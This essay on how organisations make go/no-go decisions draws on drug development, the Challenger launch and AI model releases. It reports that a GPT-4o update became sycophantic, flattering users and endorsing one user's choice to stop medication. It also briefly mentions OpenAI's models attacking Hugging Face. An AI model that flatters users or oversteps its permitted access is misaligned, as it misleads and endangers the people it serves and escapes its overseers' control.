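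Respondents also named problems not on the list, including fear of challenging authority and a preference for confirming hypotheses over rejecting them. Their remedies included expert input, more diverse teams and rewards for truth-seeking, which AstraZeneca had by then made an explicit aim of its research reform. A survey like this can't show how often the biases changed a decision, or whether the decision was worse as a result, because it records only what practitioners believe they have seen.

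### Why the best-looking project disappoints

A company can end up with inflated estimates even if every team is honest. Suppose it is choosing among several projects, and its estimates are right on average but some are too high and others too low. If it picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. The decision analysts Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse.

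*Product Development* (2019), an article by Gary Summers in Pharmaceutical Executive, gives an example with three drugs that are each worth $100 million. If the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of $75 million, the highest of the three estimates will average $163 million, even though nobody has exaggerated. The effect grows with the number of candidates. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest estimate among ten equally good projects will be too high by about 1.54 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.85 among three.

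An AI lab could see the same effect when it picks one of several versions of a model. Suppose ten versions each comply with 5% of dangerous requests, and the lab tests each on a different random sample of 500 requests. The standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the safest-looking version will appear to comply with only about 3.5%. Testing the chosen version again on fresh requests would remove this bias, as long as the lab reports the second result and doesn't use it to choose yet another version.

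When a fresh test is impossible, as with a forecast of a drug's sales, the company can shrink the estimate towards the prior, meaning what it would have expected before seeing the forecast:

revised estimate = w × forecast + (1 − w) × average for similar projects

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values among similar projects, and σ² is the variance of the forecasting errors. If the projects are all equally good, τ² is zero, so w is zero and the company should ignore the ranking. If the forecasts are perfect, w is 1 and the company doesn't need to correct them.

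Summers estimates that between two-thirds and three-quarters of the variation in forecasts made just after Phase II is noise, which puts w, the weight given to the forecast, at roughly 0.3. If similar drugs are worth $100 million on average, a forecast of $400 million should come down to $190 million. Summers also calculates that companies overvalue the drugs they send into Phase III by 25% to 45%. These figures come from simulations based on industry data and depend on the assumptions used, but the direction of the error does not. A drug that falls short of its forecast is therefore weak evidence that its team oversold it.

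A champion can also produce the curse within a single project, by analysing ten groups of patients and presenting the one in which the drug did best. Yet such a difference can be real, as it was with olaparib. Laboratory work had already shown that drugs of this type kill cells with faulty BRCA genes, so researchers had a biological reason to expect the difference. A committee can reasonably put more trust in a subgroup result if the team chose that subgroup in advance.

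Labs should take more care in shrinking an estimate towards an average when the estimate concerns danger. Suppose a new model scores far higher than its predecessors on a hacking test. Shrinking its score towards their average makes sense only if the new model resembles them, but the lab built it to be more capable. The lab should respond to such a surprising score by testing the model again.

### Testing until something passes

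Repeating a test can mislead a committee too. Suppose a safety test has a 5% chance of passing a model that ought to fail. A team that runs it once has a 5% chance of a false pass. If the team can run it up to five times and needs only one pass, and the attempts are independent, the chance becomes

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

or about 23%. With ten attempts it is 40%. Attempts that share the same questions or graders are not independent, so the figure would be lower, but it would still usually be above 5%.

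The team might honestly describe the final attempt as a test with a 5% error rate. The committee can correct for the earlier attempts only if it knows how many the team made. It could then demand a stricter test, since five attempts with a 1% error rate give a combined error rate of about 5%. It could also require the model to pass all five attempts, but that would stop many safe models. A safe model with a 90% chance of passing each time would pass all five only 59% of the time.

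Teams often have a good reason to test again, because they have changed the model in response to the first failure. But if the change did not fix the problem, the new version has another 5% chance of passing anyway, so five unsuccessful repairs carry the same risk as testing an unchanged model five times.

### When the advocate decides how much evidence to gather

Retesting misleads a committee that doesn't know about the failures. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that an advocate can benefit from controlling the amount of evidence even when the approver sees all of it. In the paper's model, a project is either good or bad, and neither side knows which. The advocate pays for research, whose results are public, and gets the same reward from approval whether the project is good or bad. The approver gains from approving a good project and loses from approving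 a bad one.

Suppose approving a good project is worth 1 to the approver and approving a bad one is worth −3. If q is the probability that the project is good, the expected value of approval is q − 3(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 75%. At exactly 75% the approver is indifferent, and in the model it then approves.

If the advocate can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it will stop the research as soon as q reaches 75%, because more evidence could only put the approval at risk. If the early results are bad, the advocate continues as long as the chance of recovering seems worth the cost of more research, and then gives up.

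Suppose that 30 of 100 projects are good, and that research costs nothing and takes no time. The advocate will bring 40 projects to exactly a 75% chance of being good and win approval for all of them, including the 30 good projects and 10 bad ones. The approver gains 30 from the good projects and loses 30 on the bad ones, so it is no better off than if it had rejected everything. With complete evidence, it would have approved only the good ones and gained 30. Each of the 10 bad approvals was reasonable on the evidence presented, but the approver lost that gain because the advocate always stopped the research as soon as there was just enough evidence for approval.

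The outcome changes if the approver can delay its decision and wait for more evidence. Approving at a 75% probability is worth nothing to the approver, and it doesn't pay for the research, so it loses nothing by waiting and holds out for a higher probability. The advocate then faces a longer and more expensive path to approval, so it abandons struggling projects sooner, including some good ones.

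An approver does better still if it can commit to a standard in advance. Henry and Ottaviani find that it should announce a somewhat lower standard than it would otherwise require. The advocate then has reason to continue research it would have abandoned, and both sides gain. If research is free and delay does no harm, this arrangement eliminates both kinds of error.

Henry and Ottaviani link the three arrangements to the history of American drug regulation. In the early twentieth century, a council of the American Medical Association could decline to endorse a drug but not demand more research. A 1938 law, passed after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people, led to the FDA gaining the power to demand more research. After the thalidomide disaster, amendments in 1962 allowed the agency to set standards before testing began.

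If research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, however, society does best by letting the advocate decide when to stop. The advocate always gives up too early from society's point of view, and a demanding approver makes it give up even earlier. The approver also ignores what the advocate would gain from approval.

This last result applies poorly to AI model releases. Henry and Ottaviani measure society's interest by adding the advocate's and approver's gains and losses, which works if the approver represents everyone the product might hurt. A lab bears only part of the harm from a release, so its chief executive would already set the cutoff too low, and giving the project team more control would not correct that. The case for announcing a standard in advance is stronger, because such a standard stops the team from ending its research at the first acceptable result and protects the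 team from demands that keep growing.

### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and updated it several times over the following year. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing another update to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by former US government technologists, includes a report that ChatGPT had endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, three days after the release began, and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

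OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked for harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some of them thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly identified sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

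OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because of users' positive reactions, and now calls this "the wrong call". The release was probably a false go even judged by what OpenAI knew at the time. The testers' warning was vague, but delaying a routine update by a few days would have done little harm, so even a vague warning justified a delay to find out what had bothered them.

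Poor measures can explain most of what went wrong. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, so OpenAI was checking the update with a measure it had just trained the model to score well on. Unlike the optimizer's curse, this problem does not shrink as the sample grows, and a much larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong answer. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

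The evidence about champions is much thinner. OpenAI doesn't say who argued for the release or what they stood to gain, and Georgetown Law lists who authorised it among its open questions. A neutral committee with the same results might well have made the same decision. The closest sign of progression-seeking is that OpenAI accepted the good scores without first following up the testers' unease. A truth-seeking team would have asked the testers for examples and written a quick test. But haste or a sincere belief that numbers are more reliable than impressions could also explain the omission. It would help to know whether OpenAI also released updates that scored poorly when testers were enthusiastic about them. If it did, it was choosing whichever evidence favoured a launch rather than consistently trusting its numbers.

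OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence is a matter of judgement and the user trials look good. This should help whether the cause was bad measures or an eager team. But the promise doesn't specify how strong testers' doubts must be to block a launch, so a determined champion could still argue that they were too weak.

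### The case for champions

In *Establishing an environment in which rigorous scientific inquiry is practiced*, Crooke (2022) argues that drugs need champions. Crooke founded Ionis, which spent three decades developing drugs that act on RNA, the molecule that carries instructions from genes. Most drugs in development run into problems that could end the project, he writes, and the drugs get past these problems only if their leaders are strong champions. People who can do this and still be rigorous about the evidence are hard to find.

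Unusual projects need this support most. The shrinkage formula gives the best estimate on average, but it moves every exceptional forecast closer to the typical value. Suppose a team correctly forecasts that its drug is worth $400 million. If a committee revises the figure to $190 million and the remaining trials cost $250 million, it will reject a good drug even though it reasoned well. Someone who knows the project well may be able to suggest an experiment that would show why it is an exception, but without a champion nobody may bother.

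Crooke gives an example from Ionis, which he founded and ran. He doubted that the company should develop drugs for the brain and spinal cord, because doctors would have to inject them into the fluid around the spine and he was unsure how safe or widely useful that would be. But Ionis let its scientists explore their own ideas on a limited budget and then ask management for more. A small group showed that the approach could work, and it became one of the company's larger and more successful programmes. This is a founder's recollection of a success, and he doesn't say how many such explorations failed. Still, the project's champions won him over by producing new evidence, rather than by persuading a committee to overlook a bad result.

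The defence is therefore strongest early in a project, when a champion is asking for a small sum to test an unpopular idea and the company bears the loss if the idea fails. It is much weaker when an AI lab is about to release a model, because the team is no longer asking for a chance to test an idea, and people outside the company may be harmed if the team's optimism is wrong.

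## How launch dates and rank weaken objections

Even when nobody champions a project, an objection to it can fail because it comes late and from someone junior. Managers set a launch date, the work overruns, and the testers get whatever time remains. When a tester raises a concern, the launch is so close that colleagues ask the tester to prove the product is dangerous, although earlier they would have asked the team to prove it was safe. A senior person, often the one who promised the date, then decides.

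None of this requires bad faith. A large organisation needs dates to coordinate its work, and when experts disagree, someone has to make the decision. But the effect of a short test depends heavily on whether supporters of a release must prove the model is safe or objectors must prove it is unsafe.

Suppose a lab runs n independent tests of a model and sees no failures. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result is approximately

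3 / n

After 300 tests without a failure, a lab can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but after 30 it can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 10%. If the team must show a rate below 1% to launch, cutting the tests from 300 to 30 blocks the launch. If an objector must produce a failure to stop the launch, the same cut makes the launch easier. With a true failure rate of 2%, 300 tests would almost certainly reveal at least one failure, while 30 tests would reveal none about 55% of the time. Managers who want to keep a launch date therefore have a reason to protect testing time when the team must show that the rate is low, and to cut it when the objector must find a failure.

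### The Challenger launch

The best-documented case of this reversal is NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, questioned people on both sides of the argument and published their testimony.

NASA flew nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and projected 24 a year by 1990. Each group preparing a flight had to wait for the one before it, so delays accumulated and left less time for the last task, crew training. Henry Hartsfield, an astronaut, told the commission that crews later in 1986 would have had so little simulator time that someone would have had to demand a postponement. Safety testers at an AI lab are in much the same position, because they need a nearly finished model and lose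 time whenever earlier work runs late.

The objection to Challenger's launch concerned the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the two booster rockets. On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would move too slowly to seal the joints against hot gas. On the coldest previous launch, with the seals at 53°F (12°C), soot had got past the first of the two seals in a joint. In a conference call that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

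Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, disagreed. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that NASA had no minimum temperature for the joints. He said Thiokol was in effect proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that under such a rule the shuttle might not fly until April. Someone else on the call pointed out that soot had also escaped during a launch at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the used boosters, replied that the colder flight had let through much more of it. When others asked him to quantify the danger, he couldn't, though he and a colleague had been trying to get the data since October.

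Up to this point it was an ordinary technical disagreement, and Mulloy's questions were fair. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about 30. Jerald Mason, its most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, made their case again and gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of it.

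Lund explained his change of mind by saying that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove the motor wouldn't work, and he didn't notice the switch until days later. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said, and nobody else could have proved it either. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, told Boisjoly that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, since five of them did not. Challenger's boosters had six such joints, and one failure was enough to destroy the shuttle.

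The launch was a false go on the evidence available that night. Seals had been damaged on all four flights with the coldest joints, but on only three of about twenty warmer flights. The engineers concentrated on the flights with damage, which hid this pattern. Waiting would also have had little downside, since Thiokol had suggested in an earlier call that day a delay only until noon or the afternoon.

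The participants never agreed about how much pressure there had been. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Lund's account doesn't depend on who is right. Once he believed he had to prove that the seals would fail, his evidence was too weak to sustain his objection, and no one had to order him to drop it.

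Rank also mattered because the people with formal authority over the launch never heard the objection. Mulloy spoke by telephone that night to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, about rough seas that might keep ships from recovering the boosters. He did not mention the seals because he considered the matter settled at his own level. At about five in the morning he told Marshall's director that Thiokol had raised a concern about the temperature and that the discussion had ended in favour of launching. Aldrich, the launch director and NASA's head of space flight all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had known. Hindsight may have shaped his answer, but the commission also thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if they had known.

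The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work features in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, calls this kind of failure "structural secrecy". It can happen without anyone hiding anything, because each manager passes on a shorter version of what happened. By the third retelling, a recommendation not to launch has become a concern that someone has dealt with.

### Google's Bard, 2023

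Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The New York Times reported in April that two reviewers on Google's responsible-innovation team had recommended blocking the release. According to two people familiar with the process, their director, Jen Gennai, changed the risk assessment, removing the recommendation and playing down the risks. Gennai replied that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the assessment.

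Bloomberg published a second account that month, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in part. It also relied on people familiar with the matter to report that Gennai had overruled her team, but it quoted internal messages too. In February an employee had written to colleagues, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that the chatbot contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. Bloomberg also reported that Gennai had advised at a meeting that a product might need to reach only 80% or 85% on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, rather than 99%, to launch.

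Gennai told Bloomberg that senior leaders from several groups made the decision, not just her, according to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"*. A Google spokesman said the company was continuing to invest in the teams that apply its AI principles, but that statement doesn't address what happened to the assessment.

Gennai's statement confirms that she edited the document, so the dispute is about whether her edits made it better or worse. Even by her account, the senior leaders may have read a longer list of risks without learning that the reviewers who compiled it wanted to stop the launch. Similarly, on the morning of the Challenger launch, Marshall's director knew what the engineers were concerned about but not how strongly they opposed going ahead. Gennai was entitled to disagree with her reviewers, but she could have attached her view to theirs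 so that the leaders had both.

Calling the release an experiment also lowered the standard Bard had to meet. That can be reasonable when a company limits who takes part, as Google did at first with a waiting list in two countries. There is much stronger evidence that the reviewers' conclusion got lost than that it was right. Bard made plenty of mistakes, but no serious harm came to light that would clearly have justified holding it back, so it is hard to say that Google was wrong to release it.

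### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI announced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and GPT-4o was the first big model it had to test under the new rules. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. The newspaper cited three people familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named for fear of retaliation. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

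A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, gave the newspaper a more favourable account but agreed with the critics on the main facts. The tests for catastrophic risks had taken one week, which he thought was enough to complete them. He acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for staff. She also said OpenAI had held back some audio and video features for more safety work and would allow more time in future.

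The disagreement arises partly because OpenAI was doing several kinds of testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes work by more than 100 outside red-teamers, who had access to successive versions of the model from early March to late June, starting about two months before the launch and ending several weeks after it. The disputed week covered only the tests under the Preparedness Framework, which mattered most to the critics. Held could therefore truthfully point to months of testing, though the critics' complaint about that week was also true.

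The launch party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies often book such events in advance and can cancel them. It does show that leaders expected the tests to end in a release. Many of the staff who complained apparently also expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed that the new safety procedure had become an afterthought. OpenAI later rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which its rules allowed release, so nothing suggests that a longer test would have changed the decision.

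In April the preparedness representative had told company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that time would be tight. They agreed on a "fallback plan" under which OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. The team also rehearsed for several weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

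A plan like this takes some of the pressure off objectors, who can ask the company to launch something slightly worse instead of cancelling the launch. Thiokol's engineers had no such alternative to offer. But the plan works only if the testers can find the problem in time and the advisory group can understand it, and OpenAI had given them little opportunity to do either.

Jan Leike, who had led a separate team on the long-term risks of AI, resigned within days of the launch and wrote publicly that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Unlike the Post's sources, he made his criticism under his own name. But he was describing the company's priorities in general, so his statement makes the complaint about pressure more credible without confirming the details of the GPT-4o tests.

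### From months to days, April 2025

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time allowed for testing less than a year after promising to extend it. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), eight people, including OpenAI staff and outside testers, described getting "just days" for evaluations that would once have taken several months. Some testers had less than a week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and quotes a current tester calling the change reckless.

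OpenAI did not deny that testing had become shorter. It told the Financial Times that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it still tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

The comparison with GPT-4 makes the fall look larger than it probably was. GPT-4 was a new generation, and OpenAI had little experience of testing anything like it. By 2025 the company was releasing models much more often, many of them modest improvements on the last, and its testers could reuse earlier work. If an automated program can run in a day what used to take people a month, the lab loses nothing by finishing early, because the formula above depends on n and not on the number of days.

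That defence works for tests the lab has already thought of, but less well for finding unexpected dangers, because a tester has to use a model for a while to learn what it can do and then devise a test for it. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. METR raised a related problem on the record that same April, saying that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and would probably have got better performance out of it with more effort.

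Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which had made testers uneasy. A short schedule weakens this kind of objection most, because it starts as an impression and testers need time to develop it before it can persuade anyone. OpenAI has not said that a deadline kept the testers from doing so.

### Who the safety teams answer to

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president as Heidecke, its head of safety, left. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) says one executive would run both sets of teams.

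A good argument for the merger is that safety staff who work alongside the people training a model learn about changes while there is still time to fix a problem in training instead of adding a filter before launch. Closer contact might have helped with the sycophantic update, since some of OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems.

The argument against this arrangement is that an executive responsible for research progress now also controls the budgets and careers of people whose job may be to slow that research down. The Rogers Commission criticised NASA for a similar arrangement. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw shuttle hardware development. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety organisations reported to supervisors responsible for preparing the shuttle for flight. The commission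 held that these reporting lines deprived safety staff of independence. By January 1986 safety staff had so little influence that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the call about the O-rings.

Yet Challenger also supports the other side. The people who saw the danger were Thiokol's own engineers, who knew the boosters because they had helped to build them. NASA's Johnson Space Center had plenty of safety staff, but they lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware. An independent department that knew as little about the joints could hardly have made Boisjoly's argument. The engineers lacked a way to take their objection past the managers who had overruled them. OpenAI's merger could therefore make its safety staff better informed but less able to stop a launch. The outcome depends on whether someone whom the research executive has overruled can still reach the Safety Advisory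 Group, the chief executive or the board.

The second change is the disputed end of OpenAI's preparedness team. In August the Financial Times reported that the team had ended in late July, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. As Constantin explains, the two sides disagree about less than it seems, since both accept that senior staff in existing teams now oversee separate areas such as biological and cyber risks. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company still has a preparedness team and that these leaders, along with one for AI self-improvement, all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. Constantin's article originally repeated that story, and the publication that ran the article later said it should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

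The original article's main concern was that no single team would see all of a model's risks together any more. That could matter if a model fell just short of the thresholds for both hacking and speeding up AI research, a combination that might be more dangerous than either result alone. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group could still notice this, but they would depend on several teams to give them the information, as Aldrich relied on Marshall. Nobody appears to have lost a job in the change, and no public evidence yet shows that it has affected a go/no-go decision.

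### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He had spent three and a half years at the company and worked on the reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson wrote that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He blames the company's culture more than any missing rule.

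He mainly criticises iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing models in stages, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the models become more capable. He gave the Hugging Face breach as an example. He wants AI companies to work with the rigour expected at nuclear plants.

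OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. Around the same time, it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to 720 The Voice's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). So its leaders do sometimes put safety before a release.

Robinson is in effect arguing about the burden of proof. A company that releases first and repairs later assumes that a model is safe enough until users or testers show otherwise, whereas the operator of a nuclear plant has to satisfy a regulator before switching it on. Iterative deployment helps a lab learn about failures while they are still small, because people use a model in ways that no tester thinks of. That approach made good sense for GPT-2, but it makes less sense when the first failure could be serious, or when it happens inside the lab before any release, as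 the Hugging Face breach did.

A full reversal would be hard to apply, however. A lab can't prove that a model will never do harm, any more than Lund could prove that the boosters would fail, so a rule requiring absolute proof would stop every release. Thiokol's engineers had asked only that NASA not launch in colder conditions than it had experience of. Even that rule is difficult to copy, because a frontier model is by definition more capable than its predecessors and so always falls somewhat outside the lab's experience. The lab would have to decide how much more capable a new model can be before old test results stop being a useful guide.

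### Whose accounts reach the public

Most of what outsiders know about these episodes comes from anonymous sources or from people who have left. Readers can't judge what an anonymous source saw or had to gain, though the source may be telling the truth at some personal risk. People who resign in protest probably took the disagreements hardest, while colleagues who thought the tests were adequate have no particular reason to talk to reporters.

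Successful objections are also much harder to see, because a tester who persuades a manager to wait three days, or to fix something before anyone outside has heard of the model, rarely makes the news. If staff object to ten launches and managers agree to delay eight, but the public hears only about the other two, the company will seem to ignore every warning even though it acted on most of them.

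But some failures stay hidden too. In June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release staff from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn regulators and the public. People who fear retaliation may never raise their objections, leaving no record of them. Counting published complaints could therefore give too high or too low an estimate of how often labs dismiss warnings.

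The companies' replies need the same caution, since their spokespeople have an interest in reassuring the public. The most reliable facts are those that both sides accept: Gennai changed the Bard assessment, OpenAI compressed its testing of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week, and by 2025 it was giving testers less time than before. The people reviewing the models were therefore short of time or had a superior who could rewrite their conclusions, but these facts don't show that a longer review would have changed any of the decisions.

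Challenger is a stronger case because the commission could question Lund, Mulloy and Boisjoly about the same conference call and compare their answers with the charts and the signed fax. No investigation of an AI release has published comparable evidence. For instance, an outsider can read Gennai's description of her edits, but not the assessment before and after she made them.

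## AstraZeneca's written criteria and its turn from quantity to quality

AstraZeneca, a large British-Swedish drug company, has examined its own go/no-go decisions more openly than any AI lab. In 2011 its scientists finished reviewing its projects from 2005 to 2010, when very few of its drug candidates succeeded. They concluded that the company had judged teams by how many drugs they advanced, so teams had advanced weak ones. AstraZeneca then cut the number of projects and set five written criteria for the rest. It later reported that its success rate had risen from 4% to 19%.

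### What went wrong between 2005 and 2010

Cook, Brown and colleagues (2014) published the review as *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline*. It covered 142 projects on small-molecule drugs, the conventional kind that chemists synthesise, according to *Business Risk Mitigation in the Development Process of New Monoclonal Antibody Drug Conjugates*. Safety problems ended most of the projects that failed in animal tests or Phase I. Most later failures happened because the drug didn't work well enough.

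AstraZeneca's drugs also failed at an expensive stage. Krol's *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (2014) explains that the company let an exceptional number through Phase I compared with the rest of the industry, and a disproportionate number then failed in Phase II. Roland and Baker's *A New Look at R&D Productivity*, a white paper from the consultancy IQVIA, shows what this can cost by modeling two imaginary companies that each bring 10% of their drugs from Phase I to an application for approval. The company whose drugs mostly fail early spends $2.9 billion per approved drug, while the one whose drugs fail late spends $3.5 billion. The second company's early research department may look excellent because it delivers so many drugs to the department that runs the later trials.

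Many AstraZeneca teams had little evidence that their drug would work. In 40% of the projects the company closed for lack of efficacy, the team reported lacking clear data linking the target to the disease, or a well-validated animal model. Even in Phase IIb, the later part of Phase II, more than 40% of teams reported low confidence in their targets. The review was retrospective, and people whose drug has failed may remember more doubt than they felt at the time. Genetic evidence is less subject to this bias. Of the Phase II projects whose target had a known genetic link to the disease, 27% had failed by the time of the review, compared with 57% of those without one.

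Teams pushed weak drugs forward partly because managers judged them by how many compounds they had in active testing. Suppose a department must nominate eight candidates in a year but has only three good ones. It will miss its target immediately unless it adds five doubtful ones, whose failures would come years later, when other people may be running the trials. Like rewards for reaching milestones, such a target puts pressure on teams rather than biasing their judgment.

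AstraZeneca's emphasis on quantity extended to back-up drugs, the compounds a company keeps ready in case its first one fails. If seven back-ups each had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 79%. But many of AstraZeneca's were only slight variations on the lead drug, so they were likely to share the same flaws. In the most extreme case Cook and colleagues found, seven back-ups failed because of the same toxic effect in preclinical tests. They had raised the company's count of active compounds without much improving its chance of producing a medicine.

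Advancing a near-copy of a drug that has already failed is a clear false go, because the weakness is already known at the gate. The projects without a genetic link are harder to classify. More than four in ten had not failed by the time of the review, so a rule stopping every such project would have caused many false stops.

### Five questions for every project

AstraZeneca called its new criteria the 5R framework. The first four below follow the summary in *Clinical protein science in translational medicine targeting malignant melanoma*.

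- **Right target:** is there strong evidence linking the protein the drug acts on to the disease?
- **Right tissue:** does enough of the drug reach the part of the body where it has to work?
- **Right safety:** is there a clear margin between a useful dose and a harmful one, and does the team understand the drug's other effects?
- **Right patient:** which patients are most likely to benefit?
- **Right commercial potential:** will the drug be sufficiently better than competing treatments for health systems and insurers to pay for it?

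The first question shows how the demands on a team changed. Suppose a drug blocks a protein found at high levels in the joints of people with arthritis. Under the old system, the team might have won approval for a human trial by showing that the drug reduced swelling in mice with an artificially induced form of the disease. But the protein might be a result of the inflammation rather than its cause, and the disease in mice might differ from the one in people.

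Under the new system, the team has to explain why blocking the protein should help patients and provide evidence. For instance, it could show that people born with a less active form of the protein rarely develop arthritis. AstraZeneca also encouraged teams to find a biomarker, a measurement such as a blood test that can show whether the drug is acting as intended.

A biomarker makes a failed trial easier to interpret because it can show whether the drug blocked its target protein. If it did and patients got no better, the theory behind the drug is probably wrong and the project should stop. If it didn't, the team may have a case for a higher dose or a better compound. Without a biomarker, a champion can blame the dose after any failure and ask for another trial. Among AstraZeneca's Phase IIb projects that had a biomarker for efficacy from the start, only 18% had failed, although those teams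 probably also understood the disease better.

Two of the company's lung cancer drugs illustrate the question about patients. AstraZeneca tested Iressa in a broad group of people with advanced lung cancer, and in late 2004 a trial of about 1,700 patients found no significant gain in survival. Researchers later established that the drug works mainly in tumours with certain mutations in a gene called EGFR. The Iressa team could not have selected patients by these mutations when the trial began, because scientists discovered them only in 2004, when it was already under way. For Iressa's successor, osimertinib, the company selected patients whose tumours had a specific mutation that causes resistance to drugs like Iressa. American regulators approved osimertinib in November 2015, less than three years after the first patient took it.

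Senchaudhuri reports in *Maximizing Preclinical Knowledge for Optimal R&D* that 62% of AstraZeneca's trials that selected patients in this way succeeded, compared with 44% of those that did not. Because both groups come from the same company, a change of leadership can't easily explain the difference. But a team can select patients in advance only if it already understands which patients should respond, so the projects that did this may have been better to begin with. Senchaudhuri was writing for Cytel, which sells software for go/no-go decisions that was first developed with AstraZeneca's scientists.

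The commercial question was hard to answer because a drug in early research may be ten years from sale, and by then competitors may have changed the market. *Traversing the Valley of Death for nanotechnology-based natural products* notes AstraZeneca's own warning that relying too heavily on sales forecasts could be counterproductive. In its early decisions, the company gave scientific promise more weight than these forecasts.

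A committee still has to judge each of the five questions, such as whether a link to the disease is strong enough, and a persuasive champion can influence that judgement. But with a written list, the team can't leave out a question it would prefer not to answer.

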